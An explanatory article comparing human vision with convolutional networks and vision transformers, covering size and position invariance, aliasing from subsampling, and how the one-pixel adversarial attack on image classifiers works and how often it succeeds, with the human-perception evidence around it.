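# Size, position and context in human vision and in convolutional networks, and why a one-pixel change fools the network but not the person

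## How a convolutional network and an eye take in an image

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture, for example as "dog" or "ship". For most of the 2010s the best classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over the whole picture, layer after layer. They label ordinary photographs very accurately, but in 2017 researchers showed that changing a single pixel could make one mislabel a picture that any person would still name correctly. Researchers disagree about why people resist such changes. Some point to a built-in tolerance for changes in an object's size and position. Others point to recognition of objects by their parts, a lifetime of watching moving scenes, or a habit of discounting stray marks as noise. Sceptics reply that suitably chosen pictures fool people too. All these arguments depend on how the network and the eye work.

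### From a grid of numbers to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a grey picture each pixel has one number for its brightness, which researchers usually scale so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour picture has three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives 224 by 224 pixels as the typical input size for a modern convolutional network. For a colour photograph of that size, the network's only input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

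A filter, or kernel, is a much smaller grid of numbers, often 3 by 3. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) describe how it works in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the picture. If all three rows of the filter are −1, 0, 1, the sum over an evenly grey patch is 0 because the negative and positive products cancel. Over a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, the sum is 3 if black is 0 and white is 1. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges with the dark side on the left, anywhere in the picture.

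The grid of sums is a feature map, which records where and how strongly one pattern occurs. A 3 by 3 filter fits into a 5 by 5 picture at three positions across and three down, so the map is 3 by 3. Without padding at the borders, a picture i pixels wide and a filter k pixels wide give a map i − k + 1 wide. Each layer applies many filters, producing a stack of maps. It then applies a simple non-linear function, commonly one that sets negative sums to zero, and the next layer's filters run over the resulting stack instead of the pixels.

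The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect it. In this example, a unit in the first layer has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A unit in the second layer takes input from 3 by 3 first-layer units, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels. Receptive fields grow with depth, but within one layer they are the same size across the image.

Most networks also shrink their maps. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, the map comes out about half as wide and half as high. The length of the step is called the stride. Dumoulin and Visin point out that a stride of two is equivalent to running the filter at every position and keeping only every second value, which is called subsampling. Subsampling discards values, but it saves computation and widens the receptive fields of later layers (from 5 by 5 pixels to 7 by 7 in the example above, if the first layer has a stride of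 two). The subsampling factors multiply from layer to layer, and Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor at 60 for one well-known network, InceptionResnetV2.

Pooling shrinks a map in another way. A window slides over the map, and the network replaces the values in the window with their maximum or average. If a 2 by 2 window holds 0, 0, 7 and 1, max pooling returns 7, wherever in the window the 7 is. Small shifts of the picture can therefore leave the output unchanged. Many networks finish with global average pooling, which reduces each map to a single number. That number measures how strongly a feature occurs in the picture as a whole, but not where it occurs.

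The last layer combines these numbers into one score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "ship" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. Because the probabilities always add up to one over a fixed list of labels, a plain classifier returns some label even for a picture of something that is not on the list. To change the answer, a change to the picture only has to give another label the highest probability.

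The network learns the numbers in its filters during training, rather than having them set by hand. The classifiers of the 2010s learned from separate labelled photographs. The standard collection is ImageNet, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) used a version with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the correct label, then adjusts all the filters slightly to make that label more probable. It usually takes a randomly placed crop of random size from the photograph, so the network is trained on the same object at several sizes and positions. However, such a collection doesn't link a photograph of a dog to how the same dog looked a moment later.

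### Vision transformers and vision-language models

According to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) reports that in clinical practice they have not displaced convolutional networks for outlining organs and tumours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so that a 224-pixel square yields 196 of them. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and then combines each list with all the others, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain. Opposite corners of a picture can therefore affect each other in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network connects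 such distant points only in later layers. The transformer has less knowledge of images built in and must learn the spatial relations between patches from scratch. When trained on ImageNet alone, the early transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size; when trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat them.

A vision-language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants that accept pictures, combines a vision encoder with a language model. The encoder turns the picture into patch vectors, a small network called a projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model produces text from the picture and the question together. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to a language model of 743 billion and trained only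 the projector (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). Most current systems train the encoder and the language model together. Either way, the model can answer in free text instead of picking from 1,000 labels.

### What the eye takes in

The size of an object's image on the retina depends on both the object's size and its distance, so vision researchers measure in degrees of visual angle, which is the angle at the eye between lines to the object's two edges. A thumb at arm's length is about 2 degrees wide, and the nail of the index finger about 1 degree. A one-centimetre button at one metre and a two-centimetre button at two metres both span 0.57 degrees, so their images on the retina are the same size. Smaller angles are measured in minutes of arc, with 60 minutes in a degree.

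Eccentricity is distance from the centre of gaze, also measured in degrees. People see sharply only with the fovea, the part of the retina that covers the central 2 degrees of the visual field, about the width of that thumb. Beyond it, sharpness falls off continuously. *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision* measured how large a gap in a small figure had to be for ten adults to reach a fixed score. The gap was 2.3 minutes of arc at an eccentricity of 2.5 degrees, 3.7 at 5 degrees, about 7 at 10 degrees and 11.4 at 15 degrees. Vision was about five times coarser at 15 degrees than at 2.5, though *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* warns that textbook drawings exaggerate the decline.

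A neuron also has a receptive field, which is the region of the visual field where a stimulus can affect its activity. Unlike the fields in one layer of a convolutional network, those in one area of the brain get larger with distance from the centre of gaze. *Visual Field Map Clusters in High-Order Visual Processing* used brain scans of people to measure fields in two areas of the visual cortex, V3A and V3B. The fields' average radius was about 2 degrees near the centre of gaze and about 6 degrees towards the edge of the ten-degree range. These figures describe small patches of cortex, not single cells, because a scan pools many neurons. In monkeys, *Population receptive fields in nonhuman primates from whole-brain fMRI and large-scale neurophysiology* found the same growth, which was steeper in areas further along the visual pathway. Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance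 for novel objects in human vision*, relate this growth to recognition, arguing that only the small fields at the centre can pick up fine detail, while the larger fields further out can still pick up large shapes.

People make up for the narrow zone of sharp vision by moving their eyes. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* gives a rate of about three jumps, or saccades, a second. Each lasts about 20 to 50 milliseconds, during which the brain largely suppresses visual processing, and the eye rests for 200 to 300 milliseconds between jumps. Someone looking at a photograph for ten seconds therefore samples it about thirty times, with any given detail sometimes falling on the fovea and sometimes outside it. The brain combines these samples into one coherent view. Outside the laboratory, objects and viewers also move, so the input is a continuous stream in which the same thing keeps appearing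 at new sizes and positions. The classifier, by contrast, processes a single grid once, and that grid is equally sharp everywhere.

### Invariance and its two kinds

Invariance means giving the same answer when the image changes in a way that should not matter, such as when a dog comes closer or moves to the left of the frame. Han and colleagues separate two kinds. Example-based invariance holds only for objects that the system has already seen in many sizes or positions. They call it computationally trivial, since any system with enough memory and training pictures can have it. Intrinsic invariance holds even for an object seen only once, because the system's own representation provides it. Their example is a new face, which people recognise at a different size after a single look. On their account, the brain may be hard-wired for intrinsic invariance or may acquire it during development.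 An experimenter has to use unfamiliar objects to tell which kind a system has, because either kind could explain good performance on familiar ones.

Azulay and Weiss make a similar distinction for position alone. A fully translation-invariant system gives the same output when any pattern is shifted, while a partially invariant system does so only for patterns that resemble its training pictures.

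A convolutional layer by itself has a weaker property than either of these. Suppose one row of a feature map reads 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, and the picture then moves two pixels to the right. The row now reads 0, 0, 0, 5, 0. The representation has moved with the image, which is called translation equivariance, but it has changed, so it is not invariant. Pooling over the whole row produces invariance, because the maximum is 5 and the average is 1 in both cases. Azulay and Weiss prove that a network with a stride of one throughout and global pooling at the end would be fully translation-invariant, even for patterns that were not in its training data. Real networks subsample, which can break the guarantee through aliasing, the distortion that appears when a signal has detail too fine for the spacing of the samples. A standard convolutional network has no such guarantee for size. Its filters stay 3 by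 3 when the object doubles in width, and Han and colleagues note that these networks rely heavily on training data for invariance to anything other than position.

### The size of a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the image as a list of numbers x and searched for the smallest list of changes r that made the network give x + r a wrong label they had picked, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They found a barely visible r for every image they tried, in every network they studied. The choice of r matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise with a spread of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person,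 but about half still received the right label.

Which change is smallest depends on how size is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures in common use. The L0 size is the number of pixels changed, with a colour pixel counted once however many of its three values differ. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The L∞ size ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel.

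A grey picture has four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Change A brightens the first pixel by 0.6. Change B brightens the first two pixels by 0.3 and darkens the last two by 0.3.

| | New values | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1 | √(0.6²) = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Change B | 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 | 4 | √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6 | 0.3 |

The two changes are equal in L2, but A is smaller in L0 and B is smaller in L∞. None of the three measures tracks what a person would notice. Shifting every pixel in a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels by one step on the usual scale of 256 shades is invisible, yet the L2 size of that shift is 224/255, or about 0.88, which is larger than change A's. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. The one-pixel attack keeps L0 at one and can give the pixel any colour the picture format allows.

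## The one-pixel attack and what a person sees instead

The one-pixel attack is a search for one pixel in an image, and a new colour for that pixel, that will make a classifier change its label. Su, Vargas and Sakurai described it in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and tested it on four convolutional networks. Earlier work had used a single altered pixel as the starting point for an attack on about 30 pixels, but according to Su and colleagues nobody had measured how often one pixel was enough.

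Most attacks before the one-pixel attack changed every pixel slightly and limited the total change. If each possible picture is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, these earlier attacks search a small ball around the original picture. The one-pixel attack searches only the lines through the original that are parallel to the axes, but it can follow each line to either end of the colour scale.

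### How the search works

The attacker needs the picture and the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels. Many other attacks use the network's filters to calculate how each pixel should change. The one-pixel attack uses trial and error, so it can also be used on a network whose filters are secret.

A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 positions, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Trying them all would take too long, so Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates by combining them. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's x and y coordinates and its new red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 255.

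The search starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour for one pixel. Su and colleagues drew the positions evenly from the whole picture and the colours from a bell curve centred on 128. For each candidate, a program changes that pixel in a copy of the picture, runs the network and records a probability as the score. In a targeted attack, which aims at a particular wrong label, the score is the probability of that label, and higher is better. In a non-targeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the score can be the probability of the correct label, and lower is better.

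The program then produces 400 new candidates, or children. For each child it picks three existing candidates at random, a, b and c, and calculates

child = a + F × (b − c), with F = 0.5.

Suppose a is (10, 20, 200, 30, 40), b is (14, 8, 250, 100, 60) and c is (6, 12, 210, 20, 80). Half the difference between b and c is (4, −2, 20, 40, −10), so the child is (14, 18, 220, 70, 30). Its pixel is four columns to the right of a's and two rows away, with a somewhat different colour. The search compares each child with only one parent, the candidate at the same place in the list, and keeps the better of the two. This keeps the candidates varied, because one early success cannot take over the population at once. The cycle repeats for up to 100 generations, or 40,000 children.

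Su and colleagues print this rule with a plus sign between b and c, which is almost certainly a misprint. They call it the usual formula for differential evolution, but the usual formula has a minus sign, and "differential" refers to that subtraction. The search would also fail with a plus sign. In the example, the red value would be 430 on a scale that ends at 255. More generally, if the candidates average m on some number, their children would average m + 0.5 × (m + m) = 2m. In one generation, the average colour value would go from 128 to 256, and the average position would move from the middle of the picture to its edge. With a minus sign, the average stays the same, and the steps get shorter as the candidates gather around a good solution.

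The search can stop early, for example once the target label passes 50% in a targeted attack. On average it took 12,400 to 20,000 trials on the three networks for small pictures and 25,600 on the fourth, or 31 to 64 generations. The score sometimes improved smoothly and sometimes jumped between generations.

Later tests do not always use this many trials. The version in Torchattacks, a widely available code library, defaults to 10 candidates and 10 steps, or about 100 trials instead of 40,000. A network that withstands the default settings may still fail against the original attack.

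### How often it succeeds

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Su and colleagues first took their pictures from a version on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Some pictures in that version are already rotated, clipped or blurred, or contain a few random bad pixels. They attacked 500 pictures on each of three networks, including pictures that the network already got wrong. Judging by the networks' overall error rates, those would be 12 to 15% of the pictures. Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each picture, one for each of the other classes, and counted the network as fooled if any of the nine worked.

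They then repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, this time attacking only those the network had labelled correctly. They also tested larger pictures, using 150 ImageNet photographs resized to 227 by 227 pixels. The network for these was AlexNet, an early classifier that is weak by later standards and was 57% accurate in their test.

| Share of pictures fooled | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 | AlexNet |
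|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, differential evolution | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% | – |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, random search | 49.7% | 41.7% | 15.6% | – |
| Original CIFAR-10, differential evolution | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% | – |
| ImageNet, differential evolution | – | – | – | 16.0% |

The usually quoted figure, 68%, is the average of the first row. The third row averages about 30%, which is the better estimate of how often one pixel overturns a correct answer on a clean picture. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on clean pictures. The counting method doesn't explain the drop, because they counted both ways on the original pictures and got nearly the same rates. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, also attacked only correctly classified pictures, using 5,000 from CIFAR-10. They fooled ResNet, a deep network in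 which some connections skip layers, on 33% of the pictures, and LeNet, a much smaller and older network, on 59%.

The ImageNet result is harder to interpret. The attack succeeded on about 24 of 150 pictures, a sample small enough that the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way. The search also used the same number of trials as before on pictures with 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have found more successes. On the other hand, AlexNet often gives none of its 1,000 labels a high probability. The wrong label it chose had an average probability of only 23%, compared with 65 to 79% on the Kaggle pictures, partly because the search tried only to lower the correct label's probability and not to raise any particular wrong label's.

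Choosing pixels and colours at random fooled the all-convolutional network on half of the Kaggle pictures, so for many pictures the harmful pixels are common enough to find without a clever search. On VGG16, random search succeeded on 15.6% of pictures, against 63.5% for differential evolution. The comparison is flawed because Su and colleagues describe the random search as 100 tries per picture, but then state that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If the first figure is right, random search achieved these results with a small fraction of the evaluations.

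A targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong label, is much harder than one where any wrong label will do. Targeted attacks succeeded 17 to 23% of the time on the Kaggle pictures and 3.6 to 6% of the time on the original pictures. Labels changed from cat to dog far more easily than from cat to automobile, which suggests that many successes involve pictures already close to the border between two similar classes. But changing one pixel could get one picture of a dog classified as any of the other nine classes, each with a probability of nearly 100%.

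The attack succeeds more often when it can change more pixels. With three pixels instead of one, its success rate on the all-convolutional network rose from 68.7% to 86.5%. Su and colleagues also list an older attack that fooled two of these network types on about 98% of pictures by changing 30 to 33 pixels.

### How one pixel spreads through a network

A colour pixel accounts for 3 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, or about 0.1%. In the first layer of the all-convolutional network, a 3 by 3 filter covers a pixel at nine positions, unless the pixel is at the border. The layer has 96 filters, so the pixel affects 9 × 96 = 864 values. The second layer also has 3 by 3 filters, which widen the affected area to 5 by 5 positions, or 2,400 values. The third layer's stride of two halves the width of the maps, but the affected area hardly shrinks. By the fifth layer, if padding keeps the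 maps 16 positions wide, the pixel can affect up to 8 by 8 of the 16 by 16 positions in every map, or a quarter of the layer's output.

The size of each change depends on the filter. If one pixel in an evenly grey patch becomes brighter by 0.5, the sums for the vertical-edge filter with rows of −1, 0, 1 are no longer all 0. The sum is now 0.5 at three of the nine positions, −0.5 at another three and still 0 at the rest. The filter now responds weakly to edges that belong to no object, and later layers combine those responses with the real ones. (Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel is a different kind of change, since it alters nearly every number in the grid but adds no new detail.)

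Vargas and Su followed this process inside ResNet with what they call propagation maps. They ran the network on the original and altered pictures and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other at each layer. At each position they kept either the largest or the average difference across all the filters. In a successful attack the difference started as a small spot and spread, and in the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map. At its strongest, the difference was close to the largest value in the original map.

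However, spreading alone does not change the label. When Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel so that the attack failed, the difference faded almost completely in one picture but spread as strongly as in a successful attack in two others. The probability of the correct label fell from 99% to 52% in one of those two, a horse, and from 100% to 99% in the other, an airplane. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks also looked much alike, except that the failures tended to lie further from the centre of the picture. Large disturbances deep in the network therefore seem common, and the label changes only if the disturbance gives another class a higher score than the correct one.

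The position of the changed pixel matters. Vargas and Su applied the colour change from each successful attack to one other pixel. At a random position, it worked 3.1% of the time on ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet. On one of the eight neighbouring pixels, it worked 31.3% and 33.1% of the time. (Random search can still succeed despite the low rates at random positions, because it makes many attempts on each picture and also varies the colour.) Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than pixels or neurons. Neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields, which fits the finding that the change worked about ten times as often on a neighbour as at a random position on ResNet, and about seven times as often on LeNet. But it still failed on about two neighbours in three, so the exact pixel matters too. This is expected if a filter gives different weights to neighbouring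 pixels, as the edge filter does.

According to an older explanation of adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. Su and colleagues argue that this accumulation may not be necessary, since one pixel can be enough. Their result shows that the changes need not cover the whole picture, but it doesn't rule out accumulation inside the network, where the first layer turns one large change into hundreds of smaller ones.

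### Later attacks and vision transformers

Since 2017 researchers have mostly worked on making the search faster and applying it to new kinds of pictures. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published up to February 2026. One newer method it describes ran 57 times faster than differential evolution. In another study, an attack on physical traffic signs succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. In a study of microscope images of breast tissue, changing one pixel lowered a classifier's confidence that dividing cells were present from 0.96 to 0.10, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time. Several defences, including filters that remove specks, did well on small pictures.

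These rates come from different networks, pictures and definitions of success, and Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by them. Most of the studies used small or uniform sets of pictures, mainly CIFAR-10. Only four of the 32 studies rated "high" for data diversity, and only two published their complete code.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues found "virtually no" studies with standardised measurements on vision transformers or on the vision encoders of models that handle both pictures and text, so it is unknown whether cutting a picture into patches, as vision transformers do, protects against the attack. They caution against taking this gap as a sign that newer models are safer or weaker.

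The design of a transformer doesn't settle the question either. In a model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, altering one pixel changes 3 of the 768 numbers in its patch. That could dilute the pixel's effect more than a filter that covers only nine pixels would. But every patch can use information from every other patch from the first layer on, so any remaining effect can reach the whole picture at once.

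Attacks that change somewhat more pixels do work on transformers. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a second network to rank pixels by how much they were likely to affect the label. Their program then went down the ranking, tried all eight ways of pushing a pixel's red, green and blue values up or down, and kept the best one if it brought the model closer to an error. With no limit on the size of the colour change, it fooled a convolutional network on 99.9% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, after an average of 980 trials. At eight trials per pixel, it altered at most about 120 pixels on average. Wang and colleagues also report high success rates on a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. Patches therefore do not make a model safe from sparse changes in general, though these results are little evidence about one-pixel attacks.

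### What a person sees

Many accounts of the attack describe the altered pixel as invisible. Morshed and colleagues call the change imperceptible to humans, and *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* describes the altered pictures as hard to detect because only one pixel differs. Su and colleagues encouraged this view by presenting the small number of pixels as a way to hide an attack.

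But their own measurements show that the changes were large. The successful attacks changed the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 levels per colour channel on the three CIFAR-10 networks and by 158 levels on AlexNet, which is about half of the 255-level range or more. The L2 measure of size does not reflect this. Changing one pixel by 130 levels in all three channels can turn it from dark to light, yet the change has an L2 size of 0.88, the same as an invisible one-level shift of every pixel in a 224 by 224 greyscale picture.

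Whether a person notices the pixel also depends on how large it appears. On a common 24-inch desktop monitor with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each pixel is about 0.28 millimetres wide and spans about 1.6 minutes of arc from 60 centimetres away. People with normal eyesight can resolve details of about 1 minute of arc at the centre of gaze, so a strongly contrasting pixel is visible to someone who looks straight at it.

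A CIFAR-10 picture at that scale would be 9 millimetres wide, but people normally look at such pictures enlarged. At a width of 5 centimetres, each original pixel becomes a square 1.6 millimetres across, which spans 9 minutes of arc. The whole picture is then less than 5 degrees wide, so wherever in it the person looks, the altered pixel is within 7 degrees of the centre of gaze. The adults in the crowding study could make out a gap of about 7 minutes at an eccentricity of 10 degrees. The altered pixel is larger than that gap and closer to the centre of gaze, so it should be easy to see as a speck unless it falls in busy texture.

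In the ImageNet pictures, however, someone who happens to look elsewhere could easily miss the altered pixel. At one screen pixel per picture pixel, the picture spans about 6 degrees of visual angle, and the altered pixel, one of more than 51,000, spans only 1.6 minutes of arc. Su and colleagues drew red circles around the altered pixels in their ImageNet examples.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gives some support to the claim that a one-pixel change is invisible to people. In its experiment, participants looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They strengthened a change to the picture one level at a time until they could just notice it. In two conditions the change affected only the red value of one pixel, and many of the 42 participants whose answers counted did not notice it even at the maximum of 128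 levels.

This change is weaker than the usual one-pixel attack, which alters all three channels by about that much on average, and red contributes only about a fifth of the brightness of white on a standard screen. The pictures also had about 87 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. The result still shows that a single pixel in a large photograph can escape notice, and that the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to what people see. Location also had a clear effect. When Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the picture of the cat, half the participants had noticed by level 37 if the changes were around the eyes, but only by level 62 if they were scattered at random.

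A person can still get the right answer in two ways. In a large photograph, the person may miss the changed pixel, and the limits of eyesight and attention are enough to explain that. In an enlarged CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, the person will usually see a speck and still call the animal a dog. This second case is puzzling because those limits can't explain why a speck the person has seen doesn't change the answer.

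It is uncertain how reliably people recognise the object in a one-pixel image, because there appears to be no published experiment that clearly compares how people name objects in these images and in the unaltered pictures. Sen and colleagues tested whether people noticed a change, not what they called the object. Morshed and colleagues report a human score of 81% for OPA2D, a system that creates, detects and repairs one-pixel attacks, but they call it "recognition" in one passage and a "human detection rate" in another. If the score measures how often people detected the altered pixel, it confirms that the pixel is usually visible. A score for recognising the object would show little about the pixel's effect without a score for the originals, since people also make mistakes on unaltered photographs of 32 by 32 pixels.

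A simple experiment could test whether people are immune to the one-pixel attack. Participants would see original and altered pictures at the same enlarged size, name the object in each, and then report whether they had noticed an odd pixel. Until someone runs it, the claim that people are immune rests mainly on the published examples, in which the object is as easy to name after the change as before.

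## The view that tolerance to size and position must be built in

One explanation of why people resist small changes to a picture is that their tolerance to changes in an object's size and position is built in, while a convolutional network learns most of its tolerance from examples, so its answer can depend on exact pixel values that make no difference to a person. Tomaso Poggio's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has used experiments on people to argue that human tolerance is built in. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem supplied much of the evidence from networks.

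### New letters at new sizes and positions

Han, Poggio and colleagues needed objects that their participants had never seen, so they showed Korean letters to people who knew no Korean. In each trial, a letter appeared for 33 milliseconds. Two seconds later, either the same letter or a distractor paired with it appeared for 33 milliseconds, and the participant judged whether the two letters were the same. The flashes were too short for an eye movement, so each letter fell on the intended part of the retina. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

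Han and colleagues tested tolerance to size by showing both letters at the centre of gaze. Ten participants compared letters half a degree and 2 degrees wide, and their accuracy was above 0.85 whether the size stayed the same, grew or shrank. With letters of half a degree and 5 degrees, a tenfold difference, it was still above 0.83. Changing the size did not reduce accuracy by a statistically significant amount in either test, although ten people are too few to rule out a small effect. Three native Koreans scored above 0.92 on the same task.

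Tolerance to position was more limited and depended on letter size. When the first letter appeared at the centre and the second to one side, participants still did well with 2-degree letters at 7 degrees from the centre, the furthest position tested. With half-degree letters, accuracy dropped significantly at just 1 degree. On a graph of letter size against position, the region of good performance is roughly V-shaped, narrow for small letters and wide for large ones. Tolerance grew faster than letter size, since accuracy fell for the small letters after a shift of two letter widths but stayed high for the large ones after three and a half. Participants did worse when the first letter appeared to one side and the second at the centre.

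### Scale channels

Han and colleagues account for these results with an eccentricity-dependent network, a convolutional network whose input imitates the uneven sharpness of the eye. The network takes ten square crops of the scene, all centred on the point of gaze. Each crop is 1.5 times as wide as the one before, and they range from about half a degree to about 19 degrees. Every crop has the same number of samples, so wider crops are coarser. The centre of gaze therefore appears at ten resolutions, while the outer parts of the scene appear only at low resolution.

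Each crop feeds a scale channel, which processes the image at one particular size. All ten channels use the same filters, and at the end the network keeps the strongest response to each feature from any channel. For example, a letter 1 degree wide in the middle of a 4-degree crop fills a quarter of the crop's width. If the letter grows to 1.5 degrees, it fills a quarter of the next crop, which is 6 degrees wide. That crop then contains the same grid of numbers as the smaller one did before, so the filters give the same responses in a different channel, and the final output stays the same. A tenfold change of size shifts the responses by between five and six channels. The method works for any shape, including one that never appeared in training.

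The same arrangement limits tolerance to position. A letter 3 degrees to the right of the gaze fits only into the wider, coarser crops. If the letter is half a degree wide, the crop must be at least 6.5 degrees wide, and the letter fills only a thirteenth of that width. A 2-degree letter at the same position needs a crop at least 8 degrees wide but fills a quarter of it, so the crop preserves much more of the letter's shape. In simulations, the network produced a V-shaped region like the one Han and colleagues found in people.

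For comparison, Han and colleagues built an ordinary convolutional network with the same layers but only one channel, at a middle resolution. They trained both networks on handwritten digits at many sizes and positions, then tested them on pairs of Korean letters, counting two letters as the same if the features from the networks' upper layers were sufficiently correlated. The ordinary network recognized digits despite changes in size. On Korean letters of different sizes it did better than chance, but significantly worse than either the scale-channel network or people. Its training had favored filters that respond alike to a large 3 and a small 3, but did not require them to do the same for shapes that no digit contains. In Han and colleagues' terms, its invariance was mainly example-based, while people's was intrinsic.

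The simulations show that scale channels are enough to produce this pattern, but they are weaker evidence that the brain uses them. Han and colleagues designed the network to tolerate changes of size, so its success on that test was expected. They also tried several ways of pooling and reported the one that came closest to the human results. The ordinary network had learned only from digits, a very narrow training set.

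### Why a shift of one pixel can matter

Scale channels deal with large changes. Azulay and Weiss studied the smallest ones, such as moving an object by one pixel, and found that networks fail on them because they violate the sampling theorem from signal processing. According to the theorem, samples can represent a signal faithfully only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. In a picture, frequency means how often the brightness alternates across a given distance. A row of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, repeats every two pixels. If a network keeps only every second pixel, it gets one sample per repeat, which is too few. The samples are either all black or all white, depending on where the sampling starts, and a shift of one pixel turns one into the other.

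The values inside a network can alternate just as quickly. Suppose a unit outputs 1 only when a particular part of an object is exactly at the centre of its receptive field, so that one position in a row of the feature map is 1 and the rest are 0. The next layer has a stride of two and keeps only the even positions. The network then sums the row, as in global pooling. The last line of the table adds a step in which the next layer subtracts 0.3 from each value and sets negative results to zero.

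| | Part at an even position | Part at an odd position |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the full row | 1 | 1 |
| Sum after keeping even positions | 1 | 0 |
| Sum after blurring with (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), then keeping even positions | 1/2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| The same, after subtracting 0.3 from each value and setting negatives to zero | 0.2 | 0 |

Without the blur, moving the object by one pixel makes the part vanish from the network's calculation. The blur spreads the response over three positions, with a half at the original one and a quarter on each side. The network keeps only the even positions, so it keeps the half if the part is at an even position and the two quarters if it is at an odd one. The sum is a half in both cases.

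Azulay and Weiss prove a general version of this. They call a feature map shiftable if the values between its samples can be calculated as weighted sums of the samples. Summing the whole map over every position gives a constant times the sum of the samples, because each sample contributes the same total weight. The sum over the whole map does not change when the picture moves, so the sum of the samples cannot change either. Global pooling therefore gives a fully translation-invariant result even after subsampling, as long as the feature map has no detail too fine for the stride.

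The networks in use did not meet this condition. InceptionResnetV2 has a combined subsampling factor of 60, so its output is guaranteed to stay the same only when a picture moves by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one in 3,600 possible shifts. When Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the output of individual layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers and progressively more often for deeper ones. A slight change of size causes a similar problem because it moves each part of an object by a different fraction of a pixel, as when the object grows from 100 to 101 pixels. A feature map that is not robust to small shifts is therefore also vulnerable to small changes of size.

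### How often the label changes

To measure these failures, Azulay and Weiss took six pretrained networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs and made a one-pixel change in four ways.

- In the cropping protocol, they cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- In the embedding protocol, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel.
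- The third protocol was the same, except that they filled the background with colours blended from the nearby parts of the photograph.
- In the fourth, they left the small photograph in place on its black background and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

For some networks and protocols, the most probable label changed in nearly 30% of cases. Cropping caused far fewer changes than embedding the photograph in black. In one version of ResNet50, the label changed for 14% of cropped photographs and 29% of embedded ones. In a version from a different software package, the rates were 6% and 20%. Azulay and Weiss judged from looking at the pairs that people could not see the difference, but they did not test this on participants.

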